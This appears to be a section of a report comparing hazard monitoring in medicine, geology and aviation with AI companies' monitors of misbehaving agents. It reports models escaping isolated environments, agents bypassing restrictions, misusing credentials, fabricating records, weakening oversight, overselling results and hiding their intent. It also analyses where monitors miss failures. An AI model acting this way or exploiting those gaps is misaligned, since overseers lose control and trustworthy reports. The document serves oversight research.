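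Operators also need evidence that the links work, and a rare fault provides little of it. To show with 95% confidence that the whole chain stops 99% of failures, an operator would have to observe about 300 real failures and stop every one. At ten failures a month, that would take two and a half years without a single harmful failure. To show with the same confidence that the monitor alone misses fewer than one precursor in a thousand, the operator would have to observe about 3,000 precursors without a miss. At nine a month, that would take about 28 years. Staged failures can provide these numbers much faster, but they are evidence about real failures only to the extent that they have the same precursors and lead times.

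## What happened when other dangerous systems were run on monitoring?

People in medicine, civil protection, mining and aviation have all left known hazards in place and watched them for signs of trouble. These fields have had enough real failures to test directly the links in the chain from precursor to stop. In some cases the chain protected almost everyone at risk, and in others people had only seconds to act.

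### Blood tests for patients on clozapine

Clozapine, an antipsychotic, is known to cause agranulocytosis in a small share of patients. This is a severe loss of the white blood cells called neutrophils, and it can make an infection fatal. According to *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias*, doctors introduced weekly blood tests after Finland reported nine deaths in 1975, but the drug still left the UK market. The UK licensed it again in early 1989 on condition that every patient had regular blood counts. The drug had not changed, so regulators were relying on monitoring alone to manage the risk.

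The UK plan for monitoring patients on clozapine has a clear *stop rule*, a condition fixed in advance that ends operation. A green result means the patient carries on taking the drug, amber means more frequent tests, and red means the patient stops taking it. Tests are weekly for the first 18 weeks, fortnightly for the rest of the first year and four-weekly after that. A patient with two red results in a row goes on a database that all three UK suppliers share, and the licence no longer covers giving that patient clozapine. Regulators set the thresholds somewhat arbitrarily, but with a wide margin of safety.

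The manufacturer ran a similar registry in the United States. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* reports that the registry recorded agranulocytosis in 0.38% of more than 99,000 patients over five years. An earlier US study had found a rate of 0.8% within a year of starting treatment. At that rate, about 790 of the registry's patients would have developed agranulocytosis, rather than about 380. A US review attributed the difference to the registry.

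That conclusion is open to doubt because it rests on a comparison of two groups of patients, not a controlled trial. In a January 2025 statement, *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, the European Clozapine Task Force cites a meta-analysis of 108 studies and 448,647 users that found agranulocytosis equally common before and after blood monitoring began in 1990. More testing uncovers more cases, which could hide a real improvement, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring halved the number of cases.

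Monitoring could still have saved lives without preventing any agranulocytosis, because patients who stop the drug and get treatment early are more likely to survive. In the meta-analysis, 0.9% of users developed the condition and one in 7,700 died of it, or roughly one death for every 70 cases. Some patients would have recovered without monitoring, so this ratio doesn't measure how often monitoring failed. To know how many lives the tests saved, researchers would need the death rate among similar untested patients.

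The precursor is at least easy to measure, and false alarms are manageable. The meta-analysis found mild neutropenia, a smaller drop in neutrophils, in 3.8% of users, and three-quarters of those cases did not get worse. If every mild case counted as an alert, about one alert in four would be real, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the worked example of the AI company.

Clozapine monitoring is weaker on lead time. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* (Taylor, Vallianatou and colleagues, 2022) reports 23 episodes of agranulocytosis in local patient records from 2007 to 2020. Only nine met the study's criteria for a life-threatening case, and in those nine the neutrophil count fell continuously and fast. As an invented example, if a patient has ten days between the first detectable drop and serious danger, and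 getting a result and stopping the drug takes three, weekly tests always leave enough time. If the patient has only six days, weekly tests leave enough time in just three cases out of seven.

The US programme for clozapine required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and pharmacies needed a reported blood count before dispensing the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped expecting them to take part on 24 February 2025 and formally removed the programme on 13 June (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). The agency judged the compulsory programme no longer necessary and said that it might keep patients from getting treatment, but it still recommends the blood tests and keeps the boxed warning on the label (FDA, 2025).

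The compulsory programme had a large $M$, the cost of monitoring in the decision rule, and much of it fell on patients who went without the drug. The programme's benefit also shrank as treatment went on. The meta-analysis found that 84% of agranulocytosis cases occurred in the first 18 weeks, and *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* puts the risk after a year at about 0.39 cases per thousand patients per year. Frequent checks are easiest to justify when operators know when failures cluster.

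### Unstable mountains in Norway and Switzerland

Åknes is a slope above a Norwegian fjord, and about 54 million cubic metres of its rock could come loose. The main danger is the wave this would cause, which the Geological Survey of Norway (NGU, 2020) estimates could affect several hundred to a thousand people along the shore.

Engineers could make such slopes more stable by draining them. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing the threat from massive rock slope failures in the Norwegian fjordlands* reports that drainage has worked elsewhere but is extremely expensive, and many of the sites are accessible only by helicopter. Norway has instead relied mainly on warning networks. Without them, according to the magazine, the building codes would make new development in the fjordlands impossible. The Norwegian rule therefore accepts monitoring in place of stabilizing the slope, provided that people can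 evacuate in time. The Norwegian Geotechnical Institute's *The risk we know about but fail to address* points out that the safety requirements in the building regulations cover only new development, so people in older houses can live below the same slope without the same legal protection.

The monitoring system at Åknes includes crackmeters, tiltmeters, lasers, sensors in boreholes, and a network of geophones that pick up small tremors, according to a presentation by Kveldsvik. Kristensen, Blikra and Hole (2010) explain that the warning centre uses many instruments because of the need for redundancy, the large consequences of a collapse, and the building codes.

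Staff are on duty around the clock, and alarm thresholds depend on how far the rock has moved, how fast it is moving and whether it is accelerating. Villages in the danger zone have sirens, residents get phone messages, and the police are responsible for evacuation. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection plans on 72 hours' warning, far longer than a coastal village should need to evacuate. False alarms are still a problem, because snowmelt and heavy rain can accelerate the slope to ten times its average speed for the year without causing a collapse.

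Åknes has not collapsed, however, so nobody has tested this chain to the end. The site therefore shows what a regulator will accept. The 72 hours depend on the belief, based on experience with other slopes and years of watching this one, that the rock will speed up for days before it falls. In April 2026, NGI was still modelling the waves that a future slide might cause, partly to help authorities draw evacuation zones (NGI 2026). Engineers are also studying a drainage project at Åknes more than thirty years after the first instruments went in, which shows that a temporary measure can last for decades.

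Scientists had monitored the Birch Glacier above Blatten, a village in the Swiss Alps, for decades before it collapsed. Science Feedback's *Glacier collapse recently buried Swiss village* describes how, over about two weeks in May 2025, a neighbouring peak became unstable and dropped rock onto the ice, adding more weight than the glacier could hold. The authorities ordered about 300 residents to leave. Nine days later, on 28 May, the glacier came down and buried most of the village. One person was missing afterwards.

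All four links held for nearly everyone at Blatten. *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier*, from the Swiss research institute WSL, compares Blatten with the Russian village of Nizhniy Karmadon, where an avalanche killed 125 people, and credits the surveillance and precautionary evacuation with largely preventing a similar tragedy. The evacuation saved people and livestock but almost none of the buildings, so whether the response worked depends on which harm it was meant to prevent. If the aim had been to save the houses, $e$ would have been close to zero, however early the warning.

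The authorities also had to risk evacuating the village unnecessarily. Residents were out of their homes for nine days while the village was still standing. Officials could accept this risk because an unnecessary evacuation does far less harm than a late one.

### Cracks in aircraft

Aircraft maintenance is closer to the earlier example of the vibrating bearing. Repeated loading causes cracks in metal, and no designer can rule them out or know exactly where the next one will start. Under the damage-tolerance approach, engineers assume a crack is already there. They calculate how long it would take to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that endangers the aircraft, then schedule more than one inspection in that time.

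Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this growth takes 12,000 flights and that inspectors look every 4,000. They then have three chances to find a crack. If each inspection finds it 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three miss one crack in a thousand. But if inspectors miss the crack because a fitting covers it, the errors are not independent, and repeating the same inspection does not improve the chance of finding it.

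Inspecting aircraft for cracks differs from most monitoring in two ways. First, cracks are repaired when inspectors find them, so the airline learns which part to fix and when. Second, designers create much of the time available to find and repair a crack by choosing structures that can carry their load long after one forms. An AI operator could do something similar by, for example, holding an agent's outgoing payments for an hour, which would give a slow monitor time to work without making the monitor any better.

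### The Brumadinho tailings dam

A tailings dam holds back the waste from a mine. On 25 January 2019, one owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed more than 250 people, most of them mine employees.

The dam was monitored with survey markers along the crest, devices that measured movement inside it, more than a hundred instruments for water pressure, and a ground-based radar (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). Drone footage from seven days before the collapse showed no sign of distress. The expert panel concluded that none of the monitoring devices had detected a precursor. The waste inside the dam was loose, wet and brittle. Under steady load it deformed very slightly for years, then suddenly lost its strength, and the slope broke up in less than ten seconds.

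The radar made frequent checks, but it was the wrong instrument. It scanned the dam every three minutes with a stated precision of 3 millimetres a month, or 36 a year. Satellite data later showed that the face had been moving at no more than about that rate. Wet vegetation and humid air also produced false readings of up to 700 millimetres a month. Scanning every three minutes is frequent enough for almost any hazard, but it does not improve $d$ if the signal is smaller than the noise.

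Researchers still disagree about whether there was a precursor at all. The panel also examined the satellite data and attributed the small movements to slow, long-term settlement. Grebby, Sowter and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors*, used a different processing method and found movement that settlement could not explain. They argue that the timing of the collapse was foreseeable. The University of Nottingham's *Brazilian dam collapse could have been predicted with latest satellite radar imaging* claims more specifically that routine use of the method could have predicted the date to within a week, about 40 days ahead.

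The chain broke at $q$ if the panel is right that the failure gave no usable sign, and at $d$ if Grebby and colleagues are right that the sign existed. But Grebby and colleagues analysed a dam that they already knew had collapsed. A fair test would apply their method to many other dams with similar movement and count how often it wrongly predicted a collapse. Engineers also disagree about the physical process inside the dam, which makes it uncertain what to measure. *Matters arising in relation to "The slip surface mechanism of delayed failure"* rejects a more recent explanation based on slowly growing slip surfaces.

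Even a perfect detector of the last signs would have had little to work with. A nearby seismograph recorded faint vibrations starting about 28 seconds before the dam visibly moved. Lumbroso, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling the Brumadinho tailings dam failure, the subsequent loss of life*, estimate that the mud reached the mine's canteen 90 seconds after the failure, when many workers were at lunch. Together that makes about two minutes. The researchers simulated the movements of 502 people at risk, assuming that they took one minute to react and knew where to go:

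| Warning | Modelled deaths, everyone on foot | Modelled deaths, half the mine workers in vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 456 | 456 |
| As the dam broke | 354 | 299 |
| 5 minutes before | 256 | 186 |
| 10 minutes before | 200 | 100 |
| 15 minutes before | 0 | 0 |

The model overstates the actual death toll, which Lumbroso and colleagues put at roughly 270 to 310. They did not know exactly how many people were in each building, and villagers further downstream escaped without an official warning. The effect of warning time matters more than the totals. In the model, when people escape on foot, warning them fifteen minutes before the dam breaks instead of ten saves another 200 people. That is more than the number saved by warning them ten minutes before the break instead of as it happens.

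Other protections did not depend on a warning sign, including a partial repair. Vale had begun to drill deep drains to lower the water level inside the dam, and high water was one of the main conditions for the collapse. On 11 June 2018 a hole lost pressure during drilling, and mud and water came out of the slope. Vale installed no more of these drains, but it kept pumping water off the surface, diverting a spring and adding instruments. On the day of the collapse, a crew was drilling on the dam to install more water-pressure sensors. The panel ruled out this drilling as the trigger and did not say whether more drains would have prevented the collapse.

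Vale could also have relied on containment by moving the canteen and offices, which stood directly below the dam. This would have put most of the workers out of reach of the mud whether or not any instrument raised an alarm. Jasi reports in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* that a committee set up by Vale itself found the company had known of safety problems since 2003, had known that a collapse could kill many people, and had done too little to limit the consequences.

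### Tours of a monitored volcano

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand where companies used to take paying tourists. It erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on the island. The Rotorua Daily Post reports that the eruption killed 22 of them and injured the other 25. The volcano was at alert level 2 at the time, meaning moderate to heightened unrest.

Scientists had noticed that the volcano was restless and had told the public, but the tours continued after the alert level changed. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Court Summary* of one defendant's case lists a failure to review the known hazards when the level changed, and a failure to give tourists enough information to make their own decision. Judge Thomas sentenced several companies in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited* (2024). According to The Law Association of New Zealand's summary, he criticised the companies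 for attending meetings and relying on information from GNS Science, the national geological agency, yet carrying on with tours after a warning sign.

An alert level describes the state of the volcano over days or weeks, and most days at level 2 pass without an eruption. Nobody on the island received a warning that an eruption would come that afternoon. Te Ao Māori News' *White Island Tours pleads guilty in Whakaari eruption case* (2023) reports that the company's guilty pleas acknowledged that its risk assessment had not properly identified the risk of a significant eruption without warning. The operators could see from the alert level that the average risk was higher, but they needed a signal for when to get people off the island.

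An operator with only the first kind of signal can still act, but must do so early and will usually turn out to have been overcautious. A company could have cancelled all tours at level 2, but it would have lost the income from many safe days. No rule required it to cancel, and the companies making the decision earned their money from the tours. The response link failed before anyone boarded a boat, because nobody had decided in advance what to do differently if the alert level rose.

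Like alert levels, forecasts of rare AI failures (such as those of Jones and colleagues) are useful only if the operator has already agreed what to restrict when the forecast gets worse.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. The aircraft had software, called MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. On 7 November, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued a directive warning pilots about the problem. The 737 MAX stayed in service while Boeing worked on the software. In the meantime, monitoring relied on flight crews to both detect the problem and respond to it.

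According to FlightGlobal, the FAA also estimated the risk and found that the system, if left unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the service life of the aircraft. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) dates the analysis to 3 December 2018. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA then grounded the aircraft.

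The agency later said that it had used the analysis to validate its directive. This defence is coherent, because a risk that is unacceptable over decades may be tolerable for the few months until a fix arrives. But if the 15 accidents were spread evenly over, say, thirty years, there would be one every two years, and the chance of at least one in any four months would be about 15%. A smaller fleet in the early years would lower this figure, as would an effective directive. The safety of flying until the fix arrived therefore depended on how much the directive improved the pilots' response.

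AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, amid what the Lion Air report had shown to be a "cacophony" of alarms. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, called this assumption "tragically wrong". The House Transportation Committee's final report covers the startle effect and a ten-second "catastrophic" test scenario by Boeing's test pilot. Both bear on whether ten seconds was realistic.

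This failure produced many warning signs in the cockpit, and the crew could hardly fail to notice that something was wrong. The weakness was $p$, the chance that two people would work out which alarm mattered and take the right steps in time. When only a correct reaction can keep the fault from causing a crash, a small error in estimating $p$ has a large effect. If one crew in ten fails to react correctly instead of one in a hundred, there are ten times as many crashes.

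The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* covers a later National Academies review of the FAA's method. It describes a process that uses subjective judgments instead of data and still produces very precise numbers. Supporting a figure of 99% with measurements would have taken about 300 realistic surprise tests without a wrong reaction.

### What separates the successes from the failures

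The most obvious difference is the time available to respond. At Blatten the danger grew for about two weeks, and evacuating a small village takes far less than that. On the 737 MAX the assumed response took ten seconds, and a slower one might be useless. Clozapine lies between these, since a fast fall in neutrophils can take most of the week between tests.

A slow precursor also has to be measurable. At Blatten scientists could follow the moving rock itself, and a blood test counts the cells whose loss is dangerous. At Brumadinho most instruments measured water levels and surface movement, which did not change much before the dam failed. If Grebby and colleagues are right, the dam did have a precursor lasting weeks, but people were using the wrong tools to detect it. Finding nothing in an AI agent's logs is therefore weak evidence that its failures come without warning, because the operator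 may be recording the wrong things.

The successful responses were also simple enough to carry out without understanding the cause. A doctor who gets a red result can stop the drug without knowing why the cells are disappearing, and a resident of Blatten can leave the village without knowing what is happening under the ice. By contrast, the crew of a 737 MAX had to diagnose a fault while it was pushing the nose of their aircraft down. Many AI agents are well suited to monitoring in this respect, because an operator can usually halt a session before investigating.

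Someone must also have the authority to act on a warning, but that authority isn't enough. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018 but relied on an estimate and let it keep flying. The tour companies could have stopped at any time but had a financial reason to continue. By contrast, the authorities who ordered the evacuation of Blatten did not profit from people staying, and UK doctors who prescribe clozapine must follow a threshold that someone else set. An AI company that runs its own monitor and decides when to shut down is closer to the tour companies in this respect.

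Monitoring also works better when a false alarm does little harm. A patient taken off clozapine because of a false alarm can lose an effective treatment, and the US programme shows that monitoring can become too burdensome even when the hazard is real. A country can evacuate a village by mistake once or twice, but people may stop leaving if it happens every spring.

### How far the comparison reaches

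People remember these cases because the outcomes were dramatic, and they know less about monitored dams that stood for decades or evacuations after which nothing fell. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often monitoring works, but a single well-documented failure is enough to show how a monitoring chain can fail. The quality of the evidence also varies. The clozapine evidence covers hundreds of thousands of patients, Blatten is one event, and the Åknes plan has not yet been tested by a real rockslide.

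Causes are also easier to identify afterwards. We now know that alert level 2 preceded an eruption at Whakaari, but to judge the decision fairly, we also need to know how often the same level was not followed by an eruption. Similarly, for the satellite data from Brumadinho, we need to know how often similar readings were not followed by a collapse.

A more basic difference is that rock, blood cells and metal do not adapt to being monitored. The comparison fails for prompt injection because attackers do adapt, so recall measured last month may not predict recall next month. False statements are much closer to the physical cases, since a model that gets a birthday wrong is not usually responding to whoever checks it. Agents that take unauthorised steps are harder to classify. The model that OpenAI described kept looking for ways around its restrictions, so an operator can't assume that its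 behaviour is independent of the safeguards.

The physical hazards also stay the same for long enough to study. The slope at Åknes is the same one that engineers instrumented in 1993, and clozapine is the same drug that caused the Finnish deaths in 1975. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one can fail in different ways and with different lead times. The developer then has to collect much of the evidence about precursors of failure again while the new model is already in use.

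## How well do monitors of AI models work?

OpenAI has published more about its monitors than any other AI company, and most of the evidence on how well monitors work comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company sharply expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its models got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) were not running on those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so their quality made no difference.

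### From a detector to a person

OpenAI announced the expanded system in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and described it more fully on 29 October. The system is a cascade in which detectors that use little compute screen a large amount of activity, and slower checks that use more compute examine whatever the detectors pass on. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes each stage.

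Activation probes are detectors that take little compute to run. As a language model turns input text into output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany worrying behaviour. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the classifier. OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.

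A language model then reviews what the probes flag. It reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and *chain of thought* (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts). If the reviewer finds signs of deception, unauthorised action or an attempt to manipulate a test, an investigating agent takes over. This agent can read more of the history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. Some of these agents look for security incidents that somebody has to stop, and others look for behaviour that researchers should study. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with outside evidence such as network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person.

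The probes may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. This adds almost no protection, since if the probes catch 90% of failures, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer to only 90.5%. But it helps OpenAI estimate how many failures the probes miss. If the reviewer confirms 90 failures in the flagged activity and two in the sample, the probes probably missed about 40, because the sample is one-twentieth of the unflagged activity. The probes would then have caught about 90 of 130 failures, or 69%.

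An estimate from two cases is rough, and it leaves out any failure that the reviewer also fails to recognise. The method is nearly useless for very rare failures. If ten failures a month got past the probes, the sample would contain none of them in about 60% of months.

OpenAI has the reviewing model check frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, without using the probes first. The reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, which would give it a known inspection interval to compare with the lead time.

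### Coverage and cost

OpenAI applies its strictest monitoring to models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It monitors every evaluation of these models, every setting where they have tools, and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results), according to Diario TI. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by somewhat weaker models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

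Outside researchers estimated a lower figure for the summer. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated monitoring could reach only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they also found several weaknesses in the monitoring, and had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published in October. Their estimate applies to the system as it stood on 21 July, not to the expanded version.

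A gap of that size would raise the number of failures that cause harm in the worked example from 5.0 to 6.2 a month. The monitor catches 95% of precursors when it covers every session, but it would catch only 71% if it covered 75% of sessions.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference (running of models) that it covers, though the amount varies, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored half of its inference compute, its total inference compute would rise by 10%. The 20% also excludes the staff who answer alerts and the work that false alarms interrupt, which both count toward $M$, the cost of monitoring.

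Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts about most other traffic page staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex use. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of all hours, so if failures are equally likely at any time, about three-quarters of them will begin outside working hours. For those failures, $p$ depends on whether software can stop the agent without waiting for a person.

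OpenAI also monitors some outside customers' use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send those cases to its own reviewers. Where the software supports it, the monitor can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This external monitoring doesn't cover every way of connecting to the models, and it may lack context when OpenAI has promised a customer not to retain data. Evidence from OpenAI's internal monitoring therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the public product, where the response often depends on the customer.

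### What Control Room speeds up

In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert indicated a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By late October, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts could pause the work automatically. OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

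A problem that monitors detect quickly can still take hours to stop, even after a person starts reviewing the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that during a live training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

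Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, shortens the time between deciding to stop a research job and stopping it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an ID. When the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether that ID still has permission. A stop order cancels the permission, and the engine then rejects the job's requests, so the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. This takes at most 35 seconds, because the engine stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests.

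| Part of the response | September run | Effect of Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the behaviour | Within 15 minutes | None |
| Starting a human review | 3 minutes | None, unless a monitor orders the stop |
| Deciding to stop | Part of about 2.5 hours | None, unless a monitor orders the stop |
| Carrying out the decision | The rest of the 2.5 hours | Reduced to 35 seconds at most |

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once Control Room receives the order. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, a faster switch alone would have saved little time.

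Suppose a monitor checks an agent every 30 minutes, an alert takes 15 minutes to reach someone, and that person uses the full 30 minutes allowed. In the worst case, the agent runs for about 75 minutes after the first precursor. Control Room's 35 seconds are less than 1% of that. With a lead time of one hour, the formula for inspection intervals gives a $p$ of about 0.48. If the monitor could order the stop as soon as it found the precursor, $p$ would rise to 1.

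Control Room accepts stop orders from monitors, which may matter more than its speed. But automatic stops bring back the problem of false alarms, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop. A stopped job can also keep running without further output from the model, so a script that an agent had already started might continue. That would lower $e$, the chance that a timely response prevents the harm.

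Control Room also *fails closed*, meaning the engine rejects all requests if Control Room becomes unavailable. At launch this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI was extending it to other research, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An outage therefore interrupts OpenAI's work, but it doesn't leave agents running without a way to stop them.

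### What the monitors have found

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on its monitoring of tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models, which read the agents' full conversations, including their reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. That is a narrower category than the traffic METR and Redwood Research examined, so the two coverage figures don't conflict. About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity, and none raised one of the highest severity. OpenAI said it had seen no sabotage or scheming, but it had seen agents that were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task.

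These are OpenAI's own results. Its main evidence of recall was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, and others they had not reported. But employees can only report the failures they notice, and those are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

OpenAI later tested its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. When it replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after studying the same incident, so the replay mainly shows that they could catch a repeat of it. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

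In the same tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. OpenAI attributes part of this advantage to having optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. Replacing a monitor's model may therefore lower its recall until someone rewrites the instructions. OpenAI's October description included no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate $d$.

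The September escape is better evidence than a replay, because nobody staged it. But a monitor that catches only one failure in twenty would have a 5% chance of catching any given failure, so one success is compatible with a recall as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. People also tend to learn about the failures that a monitor catches, because those it misses may never be recorded.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a way to produce more test cases. AI agents called auditors change a model's tasks and surroundings to look for conditions under which it misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its monitors would have caught each case. But models can behave differently in tests than in real use. In one comparison, OpenAI found that certain models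 respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, although one might expect the opposite.

Independent researchers later studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public collection and their own work. They had Claude Opus 5 judge each session against a rubric, and then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every finding Opus marked as severe. The researchers checked samples and disagreements themselves. They found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions, and severe cases of overselling, in which an agent reports more success than it has achieved, in 1.8%.

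OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts amount to at most one in 10,000 sessions, while 1.9% is about one in 50. The agents, users and definitions all differed, so the gap between these rates doesn't show what share of failures OpenAI's monitor missed. For example, the researchers could count a false claim that tests had passed as severe, but OpenAI's monitor may not have been designed to flag such claims. A count of alerts is hard to interpret without knowing what would have triggered one. The researchers' figures may also be too low, because their second check could remove findings of severe misbehaviour but not add any that Opus had missed.

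Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published monitor designs. According to a review of research papers, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies use probes first and then a language model, much as OpenAI does. Anthropic's probes use activations from all of a model's layers (its successive stages of computation), and its system evaluates each request together with the answer. Google DeepMind's probes use activations from one middle layer and check only requests.

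Anthropic's system is designed to detect users seeking help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it did well against testers who tried to defeat it. Google DeepMind worked on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which the review describes as harder. Known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every monitoring method it tried. These results support the use of probes, but both systems are designed to detect misuse by users. The results include no recall figure for agents that exceed their authority while working for honest users, so OpenAI's account remains the main evidence on that fault.

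### What zero alerts prove

OpenAI's report of no alerts at the highest severity sounds reassuring, and it does support a precise claim. Let $f$ be the probability that a session produces such an alert. If sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ sessions is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-nf}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when $nf$ is about 3, which is where the rule of three comes from. Seeing no alerts in 10 million sessions therefore gives 95% confidence that $f$ is below about 3 in 10 million.

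But $f$ is the rate of alerts, and an operator needs the rate of failures. If $R$ is the monitor's recall, counting sessions it doesn't see as misses, and $r$ is the true failure rate, then real failures produce alerts at a rate of $R\,r$. This gives

$$r < \frac{3}{n\,R}.$$

| Recall over all sessions | Upper bound on failures per 10 million sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6 |
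| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

If nobody knows $R$, the absence of alerts puts no useful limit on $r$, because a monitor that can't detect anything would also produce zero alerts. Zero alerts over tens of millions of sessions is itself a reason to check recall. It means there were no false alarms at that level either, which can happen when the threshold is set so high that real failures rarely reach it.

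An operator can estimate a monitor's recall, the share of failures it catches, by staging failures that resemble real ones. If the operator stages 50 varied failures and the monitor catches all of them, its recall is at least 94% with 95% confidence. The bound on the true failure rate is then about 3.2 in 10 million. Because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined claim has at least 90% confidence.

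The severity grades need checking too, because the monitor could have rated a grave failure as moderate. There are only 1,000 moderate cases, so a person could read them all in about 67 hours at four minutes each.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ten million sessions may repeat the same kinds of task many times without ever including the unusual situation that triggers the fault. If the sessions were split equally among five successive models, each would have only two million, and the bound for any one model would be 15 in 10 million even with perfect recall. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation.

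### Monitorability

Recall depends on the model as well as the monitor. *Monitorability* is how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal misbehaviour to a monitor. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that models often openly stated their plans to misbehave in their reasoning, even writing "Let's hack" before they subverted a coding task. A second language model could flag these cases by reading the reasoning. Penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed bad intentions didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and it taught models to hide their intent.

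If training penalises a model based on a monitor's output, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by no longer writing down what it plans to do, and training can favour either. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the example in the training data. The monitors run alongside training without delaying it.

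This protects the monitor but has drawbacks. Training may continue to reward the misbehaviour that the monitor has detected, and a run can carry on during an investigation. This approach also creates a conflict between detecting failures and learning from them. Developers want to use the failures they catch to build a fix, but the most direct way of training on those failures can ruin the monitor.

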